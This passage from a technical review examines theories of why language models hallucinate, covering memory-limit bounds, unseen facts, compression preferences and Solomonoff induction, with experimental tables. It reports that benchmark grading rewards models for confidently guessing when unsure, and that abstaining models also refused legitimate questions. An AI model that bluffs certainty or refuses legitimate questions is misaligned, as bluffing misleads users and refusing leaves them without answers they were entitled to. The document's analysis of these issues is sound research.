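memory per fact = log₂ (1/q)

With 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32. Each further bit halves it.

A simple code shows where this number comes from. Suppose the sender and receiver share a long list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1/32. The probability that one rule accepts all n facts is (1/32)^n, or 2^(−5n). The sender must therefore search about 2^(5n) rules to find one that accepts every fact, and sending its position in the list takes about 5n bits. The receiver can then use that rule to recognize every fact, but the rule also accepts about 1/32 of false claims. For birthdays, that is about 11 of the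 364 wrong dates for each person.

Forgetting some of the facts would give a higher log loss than Guo and Li's solution. Suppose facts and non-facts count equally in the loss, and the model has 5 bits of memory per fact. In Guo and Li's solution, the shared confidence is 32/33, or 97%, and the average loss on a fact plus the average loss on a non-fact is 0.20 bits. If the model instead used 10 bits for each of half the facts and forgot the others, only one non-fact in 1,024 would be mistaken for a remembered fact, but the model couldn't distinguish the forgotten facts from the remaining non-facts. The loss would be lowest if it gave both a confidence of about one third, and the total would then be 1.39 bits.

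### Why a threshold doesn't remove the errors

The best solution under log loss gives some false claims the same confidence score as the facts. Having the model assert only claims above a confidence threshold therefore doesn't remove these false claims, because any threshold that lets the facts through also lets them through.

A system can make fewer false claims by recognizing fewer facts, but it has to use its memory differently from the start. If it accepts a share a of the facts and a share b of the non-facts, it needs at least

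a · log₂ (a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂ ((1 − a)/(1 − b))

bits per fact. With 5 bits and all the facts accepted, b is 1/32 as before. If the system accepts only half of the facts, b falls to about 1/4,096. It can't fall to zero in a very large universe unless memory is unlimited or the system rejects everything.

Bloom filters, which are compact records of which items belong to a set, make this trade-off. They save memory by occasionally reporting that an item is in the set when it isn't, and the theorem gives the least memory that such a filter needs. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same trade-off by a different method. There, too, a model that has seen every fact must still accept some falsehoods if its memory per fact is limited.

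### Two experiments with labelled falsehoods

Guo and Li first trained two-layer transformers from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all 15,145 strings, labelled as facts, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled as non-facts.

As the theory predicts, some non-facts received the same high confidence as the facts. The networks held about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. In one run with a small universe, the network held 1.8 bits per string, compared with a minimum of 1.6. At 1.6 bits, the formula predicts that about a third of all non-facts receive the same confidence as the facts.

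The prediction held less well when Guo and Li gave facts little weight in the loss, since the scores of both groups spread out. When they gave facts more weight, the networks missed fewer of them, stored less information about each one, and accepted many more falsehoods. So although the memory budget fixes q in the theory, how much memory a network devotes to the facts depends on how developers train it.

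For the second experiment, they adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, to recognize 10,000 identifiers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. The identifiers were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their format alone. Across twelve runs, the information held was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Starting from a trained language model made learning much faster but didn't bring the results closer to the minimum, even for the ISBNs.

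These are good tests of the theorem, but half of the training examples were false statements labelled as false. In ordinary pretraining, a base model learns from text that people wrote, mostly without labels showing which statements are false.

The mix of examples also affects a model's confidence in its errors. When facts and non-facts are equally common, a claim that passes a 1-in-32 filter is a fact 32 times out of 33, so 97% confidence is appropriate. But there are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one. If the examples had that ratio, about 11 wrong dates would pass for each right one, and the appropriate confidence would be about 8%. A base model that retained 5 bits about someone's birthday would likewise spread its probability over about 11 dates.

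The memory limit therefore explains why a model can't separate the true date from a few false ones, but not why a chatbot states one of them as though it were certain. In Guo and Li's experiments, the high confidence depends on the proportion of facts among the training examples, and we need another explanation for real chatbots.

### How many bits a model can hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many facts language models of different sizes can store. They found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about half that when each appeared 100 times. Guo and Li's small transformers also held close to 2 bits per parameter. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for models they trained on random data.

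At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 to 29 billion bits. But these have to cover everything the model knows, including grammar, programming and arithmetic. If arbitrary facts are independent of this structured knowledge, then

bits about arbitrary facts ≤ total bits − bits about structure

Guo and Li argue that models learn structure first because it reduces the loss most, as in Pan and colleagues' account of the order of learning. Xu and colleagues divide the total further, separating information about the facts themselves from information about which facts were in the training set. They show that rules and facts compete even if the model stores none of the second kind of information. In their experiments, extra training examples that followed from rules did not necessarily help a model tell arbitrary facts from falsehoods, and the competition affected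 larger models less.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much memory is available for a particular set of facts. The adapters in the Qwen experiment held only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, roughly a tenth of what the small transformers held. To predict errors from a memory limit, researchers have to measure the available memory, and nobody has measured it for, say, the birthdays in a commercial model.

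### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a model that must answer questions, where Guo and Li's model judges claims. There are N questions, each with K possible answers, and the correct answers are random. The model sees M of them in training, retains at most B bits, and then has to answer a question drawn from all N. Its error rate is at least

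(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The second term is for facts the model never saw. It can only guess these, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first term is for facts it saw but may have stored too coarsely. Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per answer. It comes from Shannon's formula for the bits needed to keep the error rate at D:

r = log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂ (K − 1)

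where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D). Recording an answer exactly takes log₂ K bits. Tolerating errors saves the h(D) bits that would say which answers are wrong, and the D · log₂ (K − 1) bits that would correct them.

If there are ten possible answers, each takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. This is generous to the model, because it doesn't count the bits needed to record which questions the answers belong to. For 5,000 questions and 160 bits, the lowest possible error rates are:

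| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on facts seen, % | Error on all questions, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 89.1 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3 | 87.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7 | 85.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

As the model is trained on more facts, it becomes less reliable on each one while its overall error rate falls. It could instead use its 160 bits to store 48 answers perfectly and guess the rest, which would give about 543 correct answers out of 5,000. Spreading those bits over all 5,000 facts can give about 845. If only the number of correct answers matters, the best use of a small memory is to store a little about every fact, even though most answers will then be wrong.

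### Adding facts to a trained model

To look for this pattern in real models, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach them made-up facts, each of which paired a random name with a digit from 0 to 9. The rank of an adapter sets how many parameters it has, and they used it as a stand-in for memory. These are the error rates of Qwen3-8B on facts it had been taught, where guessing would give 90%:

| Facts taught | Rank 4, % | Rank 16, % | Rank 64, % |
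| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Each fact appeared in two sentences, and training went through the whole set ten times. The models therefore saw each fact equally often whether there were 512 facts or 28,672, which is the kind of control the third test requires. More facts led to more errors, and larger adapters delayed the rise in errors. The figure for names the models had never seen stayed near 90%. Three other models showed the same rise at rank 16.

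The adapters probably did not run out of room in the theorem's sense, though. Based on Qwen3-8B's dimensions, a rank-4 adapter of this kind has about 3.1 million parameters. Recording 8,192 digits takes about 27,000 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter. Guo and Li's rank-4 adapters held 0.17 bits per parameter after 80 passes through their data. Perhaps ten passes were too few for the adapter to learn so many facts without disturbing those it had already learned. Training for much longer at the same rank could show whether the adapters lacked storage or training.

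The theory also predicts that facts with shared structure take less memory. Wang and colleagues tested this by making each independent fact determine the answers to about ten questions.

| Questions | Error, all independent, % | Independent facts when shared | Error, shared, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 4.4 | 52 | 2.6 |
| 2,048 | 8.3 | 205 | 3.5 |
| 8,192 | 44.7 | 820 | 9.1 |
| 28,672 | 86.6 | 2,868 | 56.3 |

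Shared structure delayed the rise in errors, as predicted. But the error rate for 2,868 facts with shared structure was 56.3%. If the number of independent facts were all that mattered, it would have been only a little above the 8.3% for 2,048 unrelated facts. The formula evidently leaves out the difficulty of learning how the answers depend on one another.

The wording of the question mattered too. After learning 8,192 facts, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 33.4% of direct questions wrong and 57.1% of paraphrased versions wrong. The adapter's parameters were the same in both cases, so the extra errors must come from how the model retrieves a fact.

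Wang and colleagues present their bound as a limit on memorizing unstructured facts, not as a complete theory of hallucination. Real knowledge has many regularities, adapter rank doesn't correspond to a known number of bits, and the experiments used only artificial facts. The work also leaves out conflicting sources, outdated information and pressure to follow instructions, all of which can make a model state something false.

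Limited memory might also matter for text in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues put many facts into a long prompt and asked about one near the middle, errors increased with the number of facts. They treat this as an analogy, not a test of the bound. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Leon Chlon and colleagues (2025) also apply ideas from compression to evidence in the prompt, and study how the order of that evidence affects a model's answers.

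### Hallucination without a memory limit

The main rival account doesn't mention memory at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and argue as follows:

1. Count the facts that occur exactly once in the training text. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, their share of all the facts in the text estimates the probability that the next fact will be a new one. If 20% occurred once, then about 20% of the facts in further text will be new.
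2. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match the frequencies of what it predicts. The facts in the training text account for only about 80% of the facts in future text, so a calibrated model can't give them all of its probability. About 20% has to go to claims that it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training text shows which unseen claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

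With a probability of at least 99%, and under an assumption that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The bound applies to any learning method, so it would hold even for a network with unlimited memory. But Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to make errors about facts that occur many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Published articles and books usually appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala mention limited model capacity as one possible cause.

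*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two consequences of the bound: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and it does so at a rate roughly equal to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The second has proved hard to use for exact predictions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the fitted coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The qualitative relation between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination is better supported than the exact coefficients.

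In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a response as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a correction for miscalibration and another that is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. So whatever makes valid responses hard to recognize also leads the model to generate errors.

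They also explain why training with log loss tends to produce calibration. If the model gives the responses it rates above the threshold more or less total probability than they have in the training data, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such easy reduction should remain.

Besides getting rarely seen arbitrary facts wrong, a model can make errors because it represents the problem badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling the word out. A base model may also repeat falsehoods in its training text.

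None of this explains why models still hallucinate after assistant training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, then a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

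Coarse storage could explain why a model is uncertain about a fact, but not why it answers confidently anyway. Grading can explain the confidence. A model that has narrowed a birthday down to 11 dates earns 1/11 of a point on average by naming one of them, and nothing by answering that it isn't sure.

### Observations that separate the accounts

The two accounts can both be true, since a model may hallucinate about some facts because it hardly saw them and about others because it stored them badly. But they make different predictions in several situations:

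| Situation | Memory limit | Unseen facts and grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact occurs many times in training | Errors are possible if memory is short | No statistical reason for errors |
| Developers add unrelated facts, with equal practice for each | More errors on the old facts | No change on the old facts |
| Developers train a larger model on the same text | Fewer errors on facts in the text | Same minimum for a calibrated model |
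| Grading rewards "I don't know" | Fewer false claims, but the model also rejects some facts it has seen | Fewer false claims, with no need to reject facts it has seen |

Wang and colleagues' experiment fits the memory account in the second situation, though the limit may have been training time rather than memory. For the fourth situation, Guo and Li cite studies in which models that could decline to answer still hallucinated and also refused legitimate questions. We would expect this if some facts and falsehoods have the same score, but clumsy training could also cause it.

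A third possibility is that the model has stored the fact well enough but fails to retrieve it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" only for wrong answers to questions that the model answers correctly in an equivalent form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common retrieval failures are in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

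A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model should be able to answer both which band first played at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played their first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without writing out any reasoning. Rare facts were encoded almost as often as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts.

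A defender of the memory account could object that the preceding text contains clues. If a model has narrowed a date down to 11 candidates, a hundred words of context might be enough to pick out the right one, and a coarsely stored fact would then count as encoded. This objection is reasonable against the 95% figure, but much weaker against the finding that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't know directly. Reasoning adds no outside information, so the parameters must already have contained enough to produce those answers.

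Calderon and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data and may include more than once. Their results make it hard to blame limited storage for most of the errors that leading models make about encyclopedia facts, but they don't rule out a storage limit for obscure facts from elsewhere on the web.

### The memory limit and log loss

The equivalence of log loss and code length doesn't explain hallucination in either account. It holds for a model of any size, including one that stores every fact it has seen. In Guo and Li's account, errors appear only when the model has too few bits to store the facts, and they become rarer as the number of bits grows. Kalai and Vempala's argument does rely on log loss, because minimizing it leads to calibration, but it doesn't depend on log loss also being a code length.

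Log loss has a different role in Guo and Li's theorem, where it measures error. Limited memory makes some errors unavoidable, and the measure determines which errors add the least loss. Log loss penalizes very low confidence in a true claim so heavily that accepting some falsehoods is better than forgetting facts. With a different measure, or a heavy enough penalty for accepting false claims, forgetting some facts could be the best use of the same memory.

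The claim that limited memory causes hallucination passes the first of the four tests, because log loss doesn't set a memory budget. It passes the second because the theorem rules out a model that recognizes every fact, accepts no falsehoods and has only a few bits per fact. It partly passes the third, since Wang and colleagues varied the number of facts while holding practice constant, but they didn't measure the budget in bits. It hasn't passed the fourth, because nobody has shown that, for models in ordinary use, a measured memory budget predicts hallucinations better than how often a fact occurs in the training text, whether the model can retrieve it, or how developers reward guessing.

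## Whether models favour the answer that is cheaper to encode

People contradict one another in writing, so a language model's training text often contains several answers to the same question. If models tend towards short descriptions, they should favour answers that can be described briefly. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and varying how much structure the wrong ones had.

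### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

His main training set contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 · (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might be a slip in the last step, giving 2x + 11. A consistent false rule produces the same mistake every time, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

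Krestnikov started from the minimum description length principle and wrote the cost of the whole set as

L(correct rules) + L(false rules) + L(which solutions are false) + L(solutions given the rules)

One consistent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so a model should not favour either. Random errors follow no short rule, so each one adds to the encoded length. In the intermediate case, each wrong solution follows one of N false rules, chosen at random. Recording that choice takes log₂ N bits per wrong solution, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. He therefore expected models to show no preference between the correct rule and a single false one, to favour correct answers over random errors, and to favour them over a mixture of false rules more strongly as N grew.

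The first results seemed to confirm the hypothesis. For each problem, he compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the probability it gave to one wrong solution. When the errors were random, the correct solution received the higher probability in 65.3% of comparisons in a model with 3.5 million parameters and 85.2% in one with 86 million. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 51.0%. In the smallest model, going from one false rule to two raised it from 46.6% to 77.6%, and with ten rules it reached 88.3%.

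### What copying frequencies can explain

However, a model with no preference would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training text, where half of the solutions are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If the errors take N equally common forms, it gives each of them 0.5/N.

| Forms of error, N | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Result of a comparison |
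| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Correct answer wins |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Correct answer wins |

When errors take two or more forms, the correct answer is more probable than each of them, even though the model gives half of its probability to errors. We should therefore expect copying alone to produce the jump between one false rule and two. The correct answer would still be the most probable if only a tenth of the solutions were correct, provided that the errors were split evenly among ten or more forms, because each form would then get a probability of at most 0.09.

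The same arithmetic explains how a model can be more reliable than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) analyses a source that gives the correct answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any of the possible answers at random. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible answers, the correct one appears 20.8% of the time and each of the others 0.8%. A model that copies these frequencies is right about a fifth of the time if it samples from them, and every time if it always gives its most probable answer.

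In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on text about invented facts from 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model got over 80% of the facts right when it gave its most probable answer, but under ordinary sampling it was about as accurate as the experts. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share the same misconception, in which case the most common answer may be wrong.

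Arithmetic models show a similar difference between random and systematic errors. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that they tolerated random answers in up to 80% of the training data. They did worse when trained on their own earlier answers, whose errors were systematic, than when trained on similarly accurate data with random errors.

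All of these results can be explained without assuming anything about compression. Krestnikov also had his models write out solutions, always taking the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.6%. Models that only copied the frequencies in their training data would also do better when the errors were random.

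### A measure on which copying scores 50%

To separate a preference from copying, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his generator could have produced for a problem, and calculated

share = q(correct) / (q(correct) + Σ q(wrong))

where q is the model's probability and the sum runs over the whole list. A model that copies frequencies now scores 0.5 / (0.5 + N · 0.5/N), which is exactly 50% for any N.

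Copying is also the best policy under log loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of w and divides the rest evenly among N errors. Since half of the solutions are correct, its average cost in bits is

−½ log₂ w − ½ log₂ ((1 − w)/N) = −½ log₂ w − ½ log₂ (1 − w) + ½ log₂ N

The number of errors appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on w, so the code length is shortest at w = ½, however many bits the errors take to encode. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 59% would need about 0.024 bits more per solution than one that matched the frequencies.

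This undermines part of the original prediction. Random errors make the training text longer to encode, but a compressor can't shorten the encoding by assigning them a lower probability than their actual frequency. Counting the bits for the model doesn't change this, because a balance of 50% takes no more bits to store than one of 59%. For description length to produce a preference, learning the correct rules must make the model worse at matching the errors' actual frequency. That is an assumption about how networks learn, and it doesn't follow from the compression principle itself.

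Krestnikov reran the experiment with four models of each size and calculated both measures. The correct answer won somewhat more comparisons than in the first results:

| Parameters, millions | Comparisons won against a random error, % | Share of the correct answer, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 71.7 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 84.1 | 31.6 |
| 26 | 89.2 | 44.1 |
| 86 | 87.4 | 59.0 |

At 86 million parameters, the preference for the correct answer remains, but it is only 9 points above 50%, rather than the 37 points the comparisons suggest. The result was almost the same, 59.4%, with a second set of texts in which each problem appears only once.

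The smaller models could score low without preferring errors, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and the measure adds them all up. To measure this effect, he trained models on texts with no false solutions, where the share should be 100%. In a test with 18 possible wrong answers per problem, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure is therefore reliable for the largest of the four model sizes but badly biased for the smallest.

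There may also be a bias in the other direction. A model trained on random errors may give some probability to wrong answers that aren't on the list. Leaving these out of the sum would raise the correct answer's share. The control with no false solutions can't rule this out, because its models had no errors to learn.

Still, the preference appears even when errors outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that simply matched those frequencies would score 20%. Two models with 86 million parameters averaged 36.1% overall and 31.4% on problems where the correct and incorrect solutions had the same length.

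Against the main consistent false rules, the models showed no preference for the correct answer at any size, choosing it in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable as text, but on problems with solutions of equal length the range was still 46.7% to 49.3%. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common, the smallest models followed the majority. They chose the correct answer in 27.8% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 9.6% when 80% were false. Comparisons are a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

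### Longer false rules

Indifference to a consistent rule fits the description-length account, but it fits copying just as well. The more demanding prediction is that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is. Krestnikov built false systems of four lengths, which he labelled L = 1, 4, 16 and 64. At L = 1, a single rule produces all the wrong answers. In the longer systems, nothing in a problem reveals which variant of the error goes with it. These are the results at 86 million parameters:

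| L | Correct answer against the one error in the training text, % | Correct answer against all possible errors, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 51.9 |
| 16 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 71.8 | 51.3 |

The middle column rises as the account predicts, but copying would also make it rise, because a model that can't predict which error will occur divides its probability among more of them. When the measure includes all possible errors, the share falls slightly after L = 1 and then stays flat.

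The L = 1 rule is the only consistent false rule that models rejected, and they rejected it at every size, with shares from 55.6% to 63.0%. This is odd because, according to the description-length account, it should have been the hardest of the four to reject. Perhaps the rule was harder for the networks to carry out than the correct one, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is the reason.

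In the mixtures of false rules, the sharp rise between one rule and two also disappeared. For one, two, three, five and ten rules, the corrected shares in the smallest model were 47.9%, 47.8%, 41.8%, 41.9% and 38.7%. The decline is not good evidence of a growing preference for errors, because a model this small is biased towards low shares.

Krestnikov withdrew his claims that a second false rule restores the preference for correct answers and that the preference grows with the length of the false description. He also stopped relying on two other results:

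- gzip had seemed to show that models reject errors more when they are harder to compress, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across nine sets of texts. For the five mixtures of rules, the correlation with the corrected share is −0.90, though with only five points this could be chance.
- In Wikipedia paragraphs, models had seemed to prefer the original names to random substitutes, but not to consistent ones, such as "Japan" for every "France". In a simplified version of the test, each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible substitutes, and their combined probability swamped the original. Even models trained on unaltered paragraphs scored under 6%, where they should have scored close to 100%, so the test can't detect a preference.

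His surviving predictions are that random errors lose at the largest of the original sizes and that consistent rules roughly tie, except the one at L = 1. He now describes compression as an interpretation of that contrast, "not as a quantity these experiments measure". That description is right, because he never measured how many bits a network used for either set of solutions, and the preference didn't grow when he deliberately lengthened the false system.

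### When the choice of error is learnable

Another explanation is that models favour errors less when they can't predict them. The choice of error was always unpredictable in the mixtures and the longer systems, so this explanation doesn't require the preference to grow with length. Krestnikov tested this explanation with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, far larger than the original models.

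In these texts, the false answer to a · b is the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. One digit, which the model can work out from the problem, determines which number to add. A model that learns this connection can predict the false answer to problems it has never seen, which include all the test problems.

With random errors, the correct answer's share was 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. With the learnable choice, this share was about 43% to 45% from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the models mostly failed to learn it, and the correct answer's share rose back to about 50%.

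Even with a share below 50%, the correct answer was more probable than the error that the rule selects: at the two smaller sizes, it had about 65% of the probability divided between the two. Where the correct answer's share of the total was 44%, the selected error therefore had roughly 24% and all the other listed errors together had 32%, which means that the models had only partly learned which error the rule selects.

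These models may also have been less sure of the correct answer. The texts with random errors and the texts with learnable errors used different problems of the same kind, so Krestnikov couldn't check that both groups of models had learned multiplication equally well. He therefore reports a shift in the share and doesn't conclude that the models preferred the false answers.

In another version, a hash function determined the error. A hash function is a short calculation that always gives the same output for the same problem but scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can't work out the output for a new problem. The results were nearly the same as with random errors. Across all test problems, including those with answers of different lengths, the shares at 474 million parameters were 49.1% for the hash and 49.6% for random errors.

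The hash is a problem for any account that appeals to the shortest program. A very short program containing the hash function could reproduce all the errors, yet the models treated them as random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* offers a more realistic definition, which counts only programs that run within a time limit. But a hash is quick to compute, so a time limit doesn't exclude this program. The difficulty for the model is discovering the function from examples. A definition of description length that fits these results must depend on what a particular network can learn.

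### Evidence for description length from images

There is better evidence for the description-length account outside language. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. They could use the shape of the digit, its colour, or a small pattern at the edge of the picture. Each feature has a fixed cost, the bits needed to describe a rule that uses it, and a running cost, the bits wasted on each example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Over N examples the total is

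fixed cost + N · running cost

Suppose the colour rule takes 1,000 bits to encode and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while the shape rule takes 6,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total description until N = 5,000 / 0.4 = 12,500 examples, where the two are equal, and the shape rule gives the shorter one after that.

The researchers estimated these encoding lengths for each feature separately and predicted how many examples a network would need before switching from one feature to another. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. When they increased the number of edge patterns a network had to memorize, that feature's description became longer, and networks needed more examples before relying on it.

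This is a success for the account, because the predictions came from networks that had learned each feature in isolation. But the study measured the length of each feature's description by prequential coding, so a feature with a long description is, by definition, one that takes many examples to learn. The result supports description length in that sense, but we can't tell from it whether length matters apart from ease of learning. The study also used a small image task, where each picture has one label and the features predict it to different degrees, whereas Krestnikov's models had to divide their probability between two equally common answers.

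### Separating predictability from length

Krestnikov's experiment with a learnable choice of error has the same ambiguity. Making the choice learnable makes the errors predictable, but it also greatly reduces the number of bits needed to store them, and either change could explain the lower share. Storing a random choice among about 17 possible errors takes roughly 4 bits, or about a million bits for the 250,000 wrong answers in the full set of texts. Storing a choice that depends on one digit takes only the rule and a table of ten numbers.

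The evidence is also limited because one researcher did this work, and all the usable evidence for a preference comes from synthetic mathematics. The models with hundreds of millions of parameters or more trained for less than half a pass through their texts. The network's design may also affect the results, since the 56.8% for random errors came from a model built like Qwen3, while two models of about the same size built like GPT-2 averaged 51.2%.

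By the four tests, the claim was worth testing. The length of a false rule differs from log loss, and the account made a falsifiable prediction, that the share would rise, though the experiment found no rise. Krestnikov also kept right and wrong solutions equally common while he changed the errors, so frequency can't explain the differences in the corrected share. The account is weakest when compared with rival explanations. Copying frequencies explains most of the original effect, and predictability explains the flat results for longer systems better than length does, though Krestnikov proposed that explanation after seeing those results.

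An experiment to decide between predictability and length would have to make false systems longer without making them harder to predict once learned. In each system, the false answer could depend on a number looked up in a table using digits from the problem. The tables could have 10, 1,000 or 100,000 entries, which would take about 33, 3,300 and 332,000 bits if each entry is one of ten numbers. Every set of texts would contain the same problems and correct answers, and solutions of equal length. Training would continue until all the models predicted the false answers to new problems equally well. Control models would train on correct answers alone for the same length of time, to check that they had learned the arithmetic equally well.

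Krestnikov's two-digit and three-digit versions resemble this design, but his models never learned those choices well enough for a fair comparison. Prequential coding could measure how many bits a given network needs to encode each table. If models trained with the longer tables gave the correct answer more often, length would matter in its own right. If they gave it equally often, predictability would be enough to explain his results.

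## Compression and reasoning

Supporters of the compression account have an argument for why predicting text should teach a model to reason:

1. The shortest code for a text uses the process that produced it.
2. People produced some text by reasoning.
3. Training pushes a model towards the shortest code.
4. Therefore, trained models learn to reason.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls the emergence of reasoning and planning from training on log loss "incompletely understood", and the argument would fill that gap if it worked. People clearly reason when they write proofs and detective stories, but it is much less clear that the shortest code for a text uses the process behind it, or that training finds that code.

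### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The idea of a shortest code comes from Andrei Kolmogorov, who in 1965 defined the complexity of a text x as the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

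In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. It uses every program whose output begins with the text so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

M(next symbol | x) = M(x + next symbol) / M(x)

Suppose only three programs fit the text so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If the 10-bit and 15-bit programs print "a" next and the 12-bit program prints "b", the method gives "a" a probability of 33/41, or about 80%.

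No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but it comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose that a source with computable probabilities μ produced the text, and that the shortest program for μ takes K(μ) bits. That program is part of the sum, so, leaving out a constant that depends on the machine,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

and therefore

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

Solomonoff's method uses at most K(μ) bits more than the source's own probabilities would need, however long the text. If K(μ) is 10,000 bits, the excess over a million symbols averages at most 0.01 bits per symbol. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) adds that the next symbol may still be unpredictable, because the source itself may be random.

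This supports a weaker claim than the first premise. The ideal predictor encodes a text almost as briefly as a code based on the text's actual source would, but it needn't work the way that source does.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that they do. Their construction has five steps:

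1. For any text x, write a program that contains a language model, the arithmetic code for x, the number of tokens to decode, and a random seed. The program decodes x, then uses the seed to generate a continuation.
2. The trained model no longer changes, so build it into the universal machine. The program now needs only the code, the count and the seed.
3. Add up 2^(−length) for these programs over all seeds, and call the sum M̄(x). They are only some of the programs that Solomonoff's sum includes, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x).
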